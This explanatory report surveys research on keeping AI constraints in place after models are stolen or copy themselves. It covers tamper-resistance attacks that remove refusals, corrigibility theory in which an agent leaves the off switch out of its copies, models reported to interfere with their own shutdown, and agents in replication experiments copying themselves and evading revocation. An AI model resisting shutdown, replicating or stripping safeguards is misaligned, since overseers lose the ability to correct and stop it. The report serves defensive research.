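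TAR did much less for refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model, and the conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. This result is more relevant to the purchasing agent, because the company wants it to decline certain payments rather than lack knowledge of how payments work.

### How the early claims held up

Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several such defences as case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and warned against relying too heavily on them in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and another from 2025 found that TAR struggled to resist retraining and damaged both the model's fluency and its unrelated abilities.

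Researchers who propose a defence tend to report that it is much stronger than later attackers find it to be. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that defence papers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. The two groups choose different attacks and measure success differently. A defender can also stop testing once the planned attacks have failed, even though a thief would have every reason to try others.

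To make the comparison fair, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They scored how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies with every request but loses much of its general ability is of little use to a criminal.

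All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. They included the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its developers' released weights, and four versions with other defences. The benchmark tests refusals, so it doesn't directly contradict TAR's results on missing knowledge. But it leaves little reason to think anyone can currently make a refusal permanent.

Testing only at the beginning and end of an attack can also hide when a defence fails. *TamperTest* measures a model's behaviour throughout the retraining and combines the results into one score. A defence that fails after 50 steps would get a worse score than one that lasts for 450, even if both have failed by step 500.

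### Models that break when altered

Some researchers want attempts at harmful retraining to ruin the model rather than simply fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes one such method, SEAM, as making the attack backfire.

We can express the idea with *gradients*, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Let g(harm) be the gradient for harmful material and g(ordinary) the gradient for ordinary tasks. A thief who takes a small training step of size η on harmful material changes the weights by −η · g(harm). The error on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

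−η · g(harm) · g(ordinary)

where the last product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, this sum is negative and the ordinary error rises. The developer therefore tries to arrange the weights so that learning the harmful task means unlearning everything else.

The formula holds only for small steps near the released weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the damage will last through a long attack. It also assumes that the thief retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examined a self-destructing version of Llama-3.2-1B and two other models, argues that testing only against retraining is too narrow. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources, without changing the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to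 Simple Attacks* tested SEAM and TAR and found both vulnerable. Hoscilowicz considers models that break when altered to be a deterrent at best.

Safeguards that damage a model when its weights are changed don't help against an AI that copies itself. Copying doesn't change the weights, so the copy works as well as the original.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues took a more basic approach and removed dangerous material before the model could learn from it. They chose biology that could serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter worked in two stages:

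1. A program looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 8% of the main training documents did.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated tests as the one trained on unfiltered data. On the filtered subject, they scored close to chance when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others.

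The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues had added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

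This is the strongest result for any of the methods. A plausible reason is that a filtered model has to learn the information from the beginning, while a model that has learned to refuse still contains it, so retraining only has to make it available.

But 10,000 steps isn't a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost around $200. If a model with 100 times as many parameters needed the same number of steps, and each step cost 100 times as much, the attack would cost $20,000, which is still cheap for somebody who has stolen a valuable model. But a larger model might need quite a different number of steps, and the post reports no known rigorous study of how resistance changes with size.

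O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training material could be a bigger obstacle than obtaining computing power. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to obtain. They also tried to strengthen the defence by teaching the model false biology, but this didn't work, and in many cases it improved the model's scores on the real questions.

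A filtered model can still use information that it finds in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They note that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may not add much. That is reassuring if the passage contains the whole answer, but less so if a capable model could combine many passages that the person wouldn't understand.

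Filtering the training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact.

Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent self-replication. An agent that copies itself needs to move files, install software and use a cloud provider's interface. A model without these skills would be of little use to a programmer, and the agent could look up the instructions in ordinary manuals.

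### Making new knowledge harder to learn

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed blocking the routes through which a model would learn forbidden material. Many language models contain small units called gates. A gate receives a number u and passes on φ(u), where φ is a smooth function that is almost flat when u is strongly negative. Training adjusts the weights behind a gate in proportion to the slope φ′(u), so those weights hardly change when u is strongly negative.

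Gradient sealing has three stages. The developer first retrains a disposable copy on some forbidden material and records which gates become more active. These are the gates that a future attacker would probably use as well. The developer then returns to the original model and trains it to keep those gates strongly negative when it reads forbidden material, by adding a penalty

L_seal = average of max(u − τ, 0)²

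where τ is a negative threshold. A gate below τ incurs no penalty. Other parts of the objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary performance.

Li and colleagues sealed off dangerous knowledge in the open model Zephyr-7B-β while keeping at least 95% of its usefulness. After 125 steps of retraining, the sealed model answered 34.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. On the cybersecurity questions, the scores were 30.2% and 43.8%.

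The best competing method, RMU, scored 34.8% in biology, so sealing added very little there. RMU had lost nearly all of its protection in the TAR experiments. The models and attacks differed, but the contrast suggests that 125 steps was a mild test. An attack of several thousand steps would be more informative.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could be kept from learning facts it had never seen, using invented biographies of fictional authors. When the defender and the attacker had different facts about the same people, the seal gave Qwen3.5-9B no protection. The attacker extracted 92.9% of the material after five passes through the data, compared with 90.9% without any defence. The figure fell to 45.1% when the defender used the same facts as the attacker, but a developer won't usually know which facts a thief will use.

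The word "seal" overstates the method's effect. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, the treatment reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about a quarter. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues completely blocked learning through the most sensitive 10% of channels in each layer, and the attacker still learned about three-quarters as much as before, so the model evidently has other ways to learn. The method left ordinary learning almost unchanged, so honest customers could still adapt a sealed model to their own work.

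### Could a constraint be necessary for the ability?

It would be better if the model couldn't work well without its constraint. A thief who removed the constraint would then lose the model's abilities too, much as someone who copies a model but lacks the secret it requires gets no useful output.

*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) sets out a theory of how the constraint might be trained into the weights. It mainly concerns distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers and may acquire the teacher's skills but not its safeguards.

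In their proposal, each step of the model's reasoning has a "burden" b(t), which measures how unstable the step is and must stay below a limit. The burdens add up to a load

L(t) = α(1)b(1) + α(2)b(2) + … + α(t)b(t)

where the α values are weights. As the load grows, the model has fewer permitted next states. A model that has taken several risky steps must therefore continue more cautiously. The aim is a family of models that satisfies this condition:

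if Δ(ability of student, ability of teacher) ≤ ε, then Δ(stability of student, stability of teacher) ≤ g(ε)

Here Δ is the difference between the two models, and g(ε) approaches zero as ε does. A student that nearly matched the teacher's ability would also have to nearly match its stability.

The condition describes what a successful design would achieve but doesn't show that one exists. Wei and Shu report no experiments, and they keep their definition of burden secret, so other researchers would have to invent their own before testing the theory. They propose a reasonable test in which researchers train two teachers, one with the constraints and one without, and compare the students. They don't claim the method would protect a model whose weights were stolen.

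Even a successful test might not help much with safeguards. Stable reasoning is useful to everyone, so a thief would want to keep it. A refusal to pay fraudulent invoices is different, because a model needs the same skills to recognise fraud and make payments with or without that refusal. Hoscilowicz's results are also evidence against a close connection between ability and restraint, since a few words in the prompt changed a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

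Encryption makes a stolen model useless because the thief doesn't have the key. A trained constraint has to achieve the same effect even though the thief has all the weights. Nobody has proved that this is impossible for every constraint, but no published experiment has shown a language model that keeps its refusals because it can't work without them.

### What training can't provide

Suppose the company trains the purchasing agent never to spend more than $10,000 a month. The weights don't change while the model is in use, so they can't store a running total. The agent's only record of earlier payments is a list that the harness includes in its prompt. If someone deletes the list, the agent will act as if it has spent nothing. If ten copies spend $9,000 each in a month, each has obeyed the rule, but together they have spent $90,000.

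An off switch has a similar problem. The company can train the agent to stop when it reads a certain message, and an unaltered copy would probably do so. But whoever runs the copy can keep the message from reaching it. If the message were secret, anyone who discovered it could use it to stop the company's own agents.

The agent could also learn to write a note about each action, but a thief who runs a copy controls where the notes go. All of these safeguards need a bank, a server or some other party that the copy can't replace.

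### What might survive a theft

How long a trained constraint lasts depends largely on how much effort the thief makes. Someone who only wants a free assistant may run the model as it is, and its refusals will work about as well as before unless they change the prompts. A determined thief can remove ordinary refusals in minutes, and the tamper-resistant versions tested so far would probably delay them only modestly. Gaps in the model's specialist knowledge should last longest, particularly if the thief has neither good training material nor an expert to judge the results.

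Developers should therefore test what their model can do once its refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for this. In July 2025, it found little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers did such testing thoroughly. OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss the following month. It had retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the retrained model was still below its threshold for high risk.

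If training could make a constraint permanent, mistakes in it would be hard to correct. Hoscilowicz points out that safety requires a model its developer can steer, while security requires one that an attacker can't. A developer who found a mistake in a permanent constraint could train a corrected model from an earlier version of the weights, but people who had already downloaded the faulty model couldn't fix their copies.

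The company with the purchasing agent can safely leave virology out of the training data, because the agent doesn't need it to order paper. But the agent does need to know how to make payments, which is the ability a thief would want, so the company can't leave that out.

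## Would an AI pass its constraints on to a copy it makes?

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI would pass its constraints on to a copy. An exact copy keeps whatever training has put into the weights, but it has the off switch, the log and the spending limit only if the AI sets them up again, which takes extra work. Theorists have looked for goals that would give an AI a reason to do this work. The best-known early attempt fails even if the work takes almost no effort. Later proposals either assume that the AI will include the off switch or don't settle whether it will.

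### What the AI would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. They studied a simple agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. They looked for a utility function with five properties:

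1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to get the button pressed.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth requirement covers copies of the agent, rewritten versions of it, and helpers of a different design. Without it, the purchasing agent could shut down promptly while a copy it had left on another server kept ordering paper.

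Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to look for loopholes. They object to subtracting points whenever the agent builds something without a shutdown button, because this would leave the original incentive in place and the agent would still benefit from finding a loophole in the penalty's wording.

### Utility indifference

If an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 5, it will give something up to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. If it values being shut down at 15, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving. Stuart Armstrong developed *utility indifference*, a technique that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent.

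In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. U_N is the utility function for its normal goal, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

with the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

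where E is the expected value after action a. The correction pays the agent whatever it would lose through shutdown and takes away whatever it would gain. The agent then won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because f depends only on the first action and can't affect the second.

Suppose the purchasing agent can now set up a copy. Under the normal goal, a copy is worth 10 without an off switch and 9 with one. After someone presses the off switch, U_S is 0 if everything stops and −100 if the copy keeps running.

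| | Copy with a switch | Copy without a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button: U_N | 9 | 10 |
| Somebody presses it: U_S | 0 | −100 |
| Correction f | 9 | 110 |
| Somebody presses it: U_S + f | 9 | 10 |

The agent now values running on and being shut down equally, at 10 each without the switch and 9 each with it, so it leaves the switch out, however likely a press is. A penalty of a million instead of 100 would change nothing, because f would rise by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will accept any loss under U_S, however large, for any gain under U_N, however small. The correction, which was meant to compensate the agent for being shut down, also compensates it for having built something that nobody can stop.

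If an AI is indifferent to being shut down, a slight advantage either way can decide whether it keeps a safeguard. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines a simple version of indifference, points out that such an agent will accept shutdown if avoiding it takes slightly more effort, but that it might also gain slightly by using the shutdown button's computing resources for something else. When an AI copies itself, the effort of keeping a safeguard depends on where it is. A trained tendency to stop on command is in the weights, so leaving it out would be extra work. A switch in the company's control panel isn't copied with the weights, so the copy won't have one unless the AI builds it.

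*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) derives conditions under which utility indifference keeps an agent under control. One is that, whatever the agent did earlier, it can still obey a shutdown instruction, which includes stopping any sub-agents. An agent that can build an unstoppable copy doesn't meet this condition.

As a side effect, indifference would also lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly, which breaks the third requirement. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button after tails, it expects 10. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the correction makes a press worth the same.

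### Giving the agent a reason to keep the switch

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) attributes part of the failure to the model that Soares and colleagues used. Nothing in their agent's world can alter its utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the function inside the simulated world, where the agent and others can change it. The agent then usually has an incentive to preserve the function, including the part that deals with shutdown.

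Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button, it loses 2 points for each petrol car instead. It can also build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent that either obeys stop signals or ignores them. Both types cost the same, and an agent with only the indifference correction has no preference between them.

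Holtman then subtracted 10,000 points in any situation where an agent with the after-button goal could no longer reach a minimum score. An unstoppable petrol line would create such a situation, so the agent built the stoppable one.

The penalty works only if the after-button score counts the damage. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that makes petrol engines but no complete cars. The score counts cars, so the main agent has no reason to make this sub-agent stoppable. The same problem could arise with the purchasing agent if its score counted only payments from the company's account and its copy spent money from somewhere else.

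For these cases, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent should want to keep control of its helpers, even if that takes more resources, because it can't be sure which tasks it will need done later. Holtman's claim to meet the fourth requirement depends on this assumption, which the proofs don't derive.

It is plausible that an AI would pass its constraints on to a specialised helper, but less so for a full copy, which has the same goals as the original and needs less supervision. An agent might also keep control of the copy for itself and give the company none. If the company then shut down the original, nobody could use the copy's off switch.

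Holtman also suggests making components with stop functions cheaper than those without. If a switch saved the purchasing agent 1 instead of costing 1, a copy with a switch would be worth 11, so the agent would include the switch. But a lower price can't influence an AI that makes its copy from files it already has.

Even an agent that protects its own constraints may give them up if offered enough in return. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed the indifference correction from its successor. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world.

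### Preferences that small costs can't tip

Utility indifference requires an exact balance, which a utility loss of 1 can upset. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes *incomplete preferences* instead. For example, a person may be unable to choose between two very different jobs, even after one employer offers $100 more. If the jobs had been exactly equally good, the extra $100 would have decided the choice.

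Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The proposal, called POST, is to train agents that have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where an agent's life ends when somebody shuts it down. No improvement, however large, would make such an agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Under some further conditions, it won't give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

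This is meant to avoid an earlier result of Thornley's. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the result and its assumptions.

To train such an agent, researchers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life, and stop it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose at random. The forum post *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in unfamiliar settings. This is encouraging evidence about an agent's own shutdown, but it doesn't show what the agent would build into a copy.

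Incomplete preferences don't solve the example of the missing switch. If the original purchasing agent runs for exactly a week, a copy without a switch is worth 10 to it and a copy with one is worth 9. The original's life is equally long either way, so it prefers the copy worth more and leaves the switch out. The same is true if it runs for a day or a year. Thornley concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee here, because an agent would create sub-agents if doing so looked worthwhile for every possible length of its own life.

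Thornley offers two reasons for optimism. The first is that exact copies are easy to make and would have the same incomplete preferences as the original agent. To make a copy that resisted shutdown, the agent would have to retrain it without damaging its abilities, and would then face the problem of getting the copy to do what the original wanted.

This is a good argument about an AI that can read its own weights, but it doesn't apply to one that can't, such as the Claude and GPT agents that installed Qwen's weights in the Palisade experiments. And even if an exact copy doesn't resist shutdown, someone has to be able to find it and get a command to it to shut it down.

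Thornley's second reason is that these agents won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, so they won't make sacrifices to create sub-agents secretly, and people will probably notice the sub-agents being created. But if people would delete a copy they noticed, even an original that didn't care how long it ran itself might make sacrifices to hide the copy. Thornley would then need to give a further reason why the agent doesn't care how long its copy runs.

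### Obedience ahead of the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the most ambitious claim, a guarantee that extends to agents that create further agents. Nayebi first shows that no single ordinary reward can meet all five requirements in every environment. The proposed agent therefore has five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. It waits for a person's approval before acting.
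2. It keeps the off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids effects that are hard to reverse.
5. It does its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen so that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. If the task score runs from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 would work in the simplest case. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 14 after multiplying by the weight of 7. By acting without approval, the agent could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for reversibility and 2 for the task, a total of 13, so it waits.

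Nayebi's model includes an action called "spawn", which starts a new agent from given code, weights or a prompt. The purchasing agent would have to ask before using it. Nayebi defines spawn to give every new agent the same five scores, so the purchasing agent can't leave the switch out. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass its values on.

This could be a sensible rule for a harness. A developer could provide a single command that starts sub-agents with the same limits every time. But an agent with command-line access can copy files and start a program without that command, as the agents in the replication experiments did.

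The guarantee is also weak over long periods. Training will estimate the five scores imperfectly, and Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of a violation multiplies the error by, among other things,

(γ^(−T) − 1) / (γ^(−1) − 1)

T is the number of rounds, and γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one. With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 17 for ten rounds and about 339,000 for a hundred. Unless the error is tiny, the formula's upper limit on the probability soon exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. The true risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show this.

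Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check a descendant whose values somebody has overwritten. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic only if a given program finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program would finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this.

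One can still check an agent's behaviour for a limited number of steps. An exact copy does not need this check, because anyone with access to the file can use a hash to show that its weights match the original's.

### What developers ask of their models

Nobody has built the five separate scores into a leading language model. Developers usually train models on a single score that combines helpfulness, honesty and safety. Nayebi objects that this doesn't ensure obedience takes priority when these goals conflict. Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

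Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to attempt self-exfiltration or evade monitoring. It also tells them not to influence the training of any AI model, including themselves, in ways that the people they work for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. A Claude model that helps develop another model should follow the instructions it is given and not try to preserve its own traits. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from adopting self-preservation, shutdown avoidance or resource gathering as goals of their own.

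These rules mainly cover whether an AI may copy itself or shape a successor, and much less which safeguards a copy should have. An AI that knowingly copies itself against the rules has already ignored one constraint, so we have less reason to expect it to pass on the others. Inheritance matters more when the copying is permitted, or when the AI wrongly believes it is.

The rule about successors also means that an AI should pass on a constraint because the developer wants the successor to have it, not merely because the AI approves of it. An AI that felt free to preserve its good traits in a successor could preserve its mistakes in the same way.

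The documents describe how developers want models to behave, but models don't always do so. In tests, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown when a task was unfinished. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

### Limits that get lost in delegation

Agents already start other agents as part of ordinary work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one agent divides a task among several sub-agents, which may delegate parts of their work further. Each agent needs some authority to act, and an attacker could target any of them.

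A limit can disappear from a chain of agents even if no agent has a reason to remove it. For example, a company might tell its purchasing agent to pay this month's invoices but to get approval for new suppliers. The agent then tells a sub-agent to "pay these twelve invoices". If the sub-agent has never seen the rule about new suppliers, it can follow its instructions and still pay a new supplier without approval.

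*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of gap. A principal agent receives a task, usually with a deadline or high stakes written into its system prompt. It can refuse the task, do the work itself, forward the task unchanged or forward an altered version, such as one that omits sensitive context or rephrases the purpose. The subordinate agent sees only what the principal sends, not the original task or the principal's reasoning. In another version, the subordinate also has tools, so it can act on the instruction as well as answer it.

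This design can distinguish a subordinate that receives the full request and complies from one that might have refused the full request but received only a harmless-looking part of it. These failures look the same from outside. Better refusal training could help with the first, while the second requires the harness to attach the original limits to every delegated task.

Neither this design nor the replication experiments give an agent the choice described in the worked example. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and gave them no off switch to pass on. The prompt that one agent passed down its chain of copies contained only an instruction to keep replicating.

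A direct test would let an agent set up a helper with or without a working stop function, and vary how much extra time the stop function takes. If the agent included the stop function when it added no time but left it out when it added five minutes, the agent would be behaving much like the one in the table. Researchers could also vary whether the instructions mentioned the stop function, to distinguish an agent that forgets it from one that decides against it. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

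### What inheritance would achieve

An AI that reliably passed on its constraints could restore the safeguards that copying normally leaves behind. It could connect the copy to the company's log, keep the approval step in the harness and tell the company where the copy was running.

An AI would have to pass its constraints on very reliably for them to survive repeated copying. If a parent with the constraint has a 99% chance of passing it to each copy, and no copy regains it once it is lost, about 90% of copies still have it after ten generations and 37% after a hundred. If every agent makes two copies, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, and about 98 of them lack the constraint. Those 98 may also spread faster than the rest, since nobody can stop them with the usual command.

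Passing constraints on to copies would not protect a stolen model, because a thief can retrain the model or run its weights without asking it to set up logs or failsafes. This would help only if the AI did the copying and nobody altered the copy afterwards.

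## How can an unconstrained copy be recognised and cut off?

Banks, cloud companies and websites can refuse to deal with an AI that doesn't prove its safeguards are in place. A copy that loses access to these services can do much less, even if it keeps running. But such proof was still a research prototype in 2026, and a copy can avoid many checks by posing as a person or using someone else's account. Nobody has a reliable way to shut down copies that have spread widely. The main laws on advanced AI require developers to report some escapes, but not to stop a copy they no longer control.

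### How an agent can prove that its guardrail ran

A *guardrail* is a filter that checks an agent's answers or actions, either against fixed rules or by predicting whether they are safe. Someone who deals with an agent over the internet can't see whether it has one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the operator to prove that the agent has a guardrail without publishing the agent, whose prompts may be a trade secret. Like confidential inference, the system relies on a trusted execution environment and remote attestation.

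Suppose a supplier wants proof that every message from our purchasing agent has passed a fraud filter. The system would work like this:

1. The company puts the filter and its settings into a *wrapper*, a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. Anyone may read the wrapper's code.
2. The company starts the wrapper inside the protected area, and the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement m.
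3. The wrapper loads the agent. The agent stays private, and the measurement doesn't cover it.
4. The supplier sends a message x. The agent drafts a reply, the filter checks it, and the wrapper produces the final response r.
5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the processor signs a statement that contains m and d.
6. The supplier checks the signature, computes the hash of the public wrapper and compares it with m. It then hashes the message and the response and compares the result with d.

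If the company removes the filter, m changes, and if it alters the response afterwards, d no longer matches. The supplier can check all this offline without an outside auditor, but it has to trust whoever provides the protected area, which was Amazon in the tests.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents and simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks caught every case. This shows that the software works as designed, but the trials did not include a skilled attacker trying to break into the protected area.

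Running the agent and its guardrails this way took 25% to 38% longer. In one test, the average answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing the statement added a tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, an 18-fold increase, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to stay in memory. The total is still only about $140 a month.

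### What the proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can test harmful answers on it in private until one gets through.

An agent that could run its own commands inside the wrapper's protected area might be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator load the agent only as text that the wrapper can't execute. In their experiments, the language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the protected area and the wrapper contacted it over the internet, so the proof covered the path an answer took but not the weights that produced it.

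The wrapper accepts any agent, so a thief could load a stolen copy of the purchasing agent into it and get a valid proof. The supplier may not mind, because the copy's messages have still passed the fraud filter. But the supplier wouldn't know that it was dealing with a copy or what the thief was doing elsewhere. The thief could run one copy in the wrapper for suppliers who ask for proof and another without a filter for everyone else.

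A proof of guardrail can restore a safeguard, but only in dealings with parties that require the proof. The supplier needs a separate proof of identity to find out who is responsible for an agent.

### Agent identity in 2026

A web browser normally identifies itself with a short line of text called a *user agent*. Any program can send any text in this line, so it doesn't prove which program sent it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) recommends that AI agents sign their identifying information instead.

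The leading method is *Web Bot Auth*. An agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) requires the signature to cover the website or page the request is for, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. A supplier that intercepted one of the purchasing agent's requests therefore couldn't reuse it on another supplier's website, or on its own website after the signature expires.

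Several large companies adopted the method in 2026. According to CHEQ, which sells bot protection, Shopify announced in May that it signs its agents' requests, and Google began signing requests from some of its bots in June. CHEQ also says that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent and that Amazon supports the method in a browser for agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the version of the method published on 1 September, was an IETF working-group draft and not yet a formal standard.

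Most agents disclosed much less about their identity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six used Chrome-like identifiers and home or local network addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. For 21 agents, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

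Other schemes are for agents that work inside a company or deal directly with other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an IETF draft that would give each agent a certificate, and Google's A2A protocol, in which an agent presents a card that its publisher may sign. Only six of the 30 agents in the index supported A2A, all six on business platforms. *AgentDID* (2026) concludes that the systems agents use to interact generally lack effective ways to check identity. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the subject in February 2026. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) lists that paper alongside a wider NIST initiative on agent standards.

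No one seems to have published figures on how much agent traffic is signed, or how many services refuse unsigned requests from agents. A shop that refused them today would lose many honest customers, and operators have little reason to sign requests if shops accept unsigned ones.

A signature also identifies whoever has the key, who may not be the intended agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, and so can a copied agent. If someone takes only the purchasing agent's weights, the copy can't sign as the original. If they also take a key stored among the harness files, websites can't tell the copy from the original. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in a security chip or on a separate signing server.

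### One copy loses its accounts

Suppose the purchasing agent has copied itself to a rented server, along with its harness, its prompt and every password it could find. The company notices the transfer and starts revoking the copy's access.

| What the copy uses | Who can cut it off | How the copy might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The company's bank account | The company or the bank | A stolen account, or a person who makes payments for it |
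| Supplier websites | The company, by withdrawing the signing key | Browsing as if it were a person |
| The company's email | The company | A new free account |
| A rented server | The cloud provider | A different provider, or a hijacked machine |
| A model on a developer's servers | The developer | An open-weight model |

The last row matters only if the agent sends its requests to somebody else's model. In that case the developer can stop every copy that uses the account at once.

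Withdrawing a credential doesn't always work immediately. Many services give an agent a temporary pass, for example one that lasts an hour. If a website checks only the expiry time, a pass that the agent copied ten minutes after receiving it will work for another 50 minutes, even if the company cancels it. During that time, the copy could create new accounts or keys, so the company has to look for these too. A website can reject cancelled passes sooner by also checking a list of them.

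If a copy uses the same credentials as the original agent, cutting off the copy will also cut off the original. The company can avoid this by giving every instance its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal version, in which an operator must register every new agent as soon as an existing one creates it. The operator would set the policy in advance, because agents can replicate too quickly for anyone to consider each case. Spending limits would restrict how much computing power an agent could buy for its copies, and registered agents might have to report any unregistered ones they encountered.

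Registration could work well for permitted copies. An escaped copy wouldn't register, and other agents might not recognise it if it used the original's credentials. The duty to report might also produce many false alarms while most honest agents were unregistered.

If the company does everything right, the copy has lost the identity it started with, but it can try to get another. It could use a stolen account, whose owner has already passed the bank's checks. It could also find a human helper to take the identity checks on its behalf and open a bank account or rent a server. The helper might know what they were doing, or might think they were working for an ordinary employer they had never met.

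Running a copy does not cost much. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware costs $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models and $5 to $8 for Qwen3.5-122B, so a copy would need to bring in about $720 to $5,800 a month. A purchasing agent that knows how to process invoices may be able to get this money by forging them. Air and colleagues expect that the most capable models may need substantially more hardware and specialised infrastructure, which would make them harder to hide.

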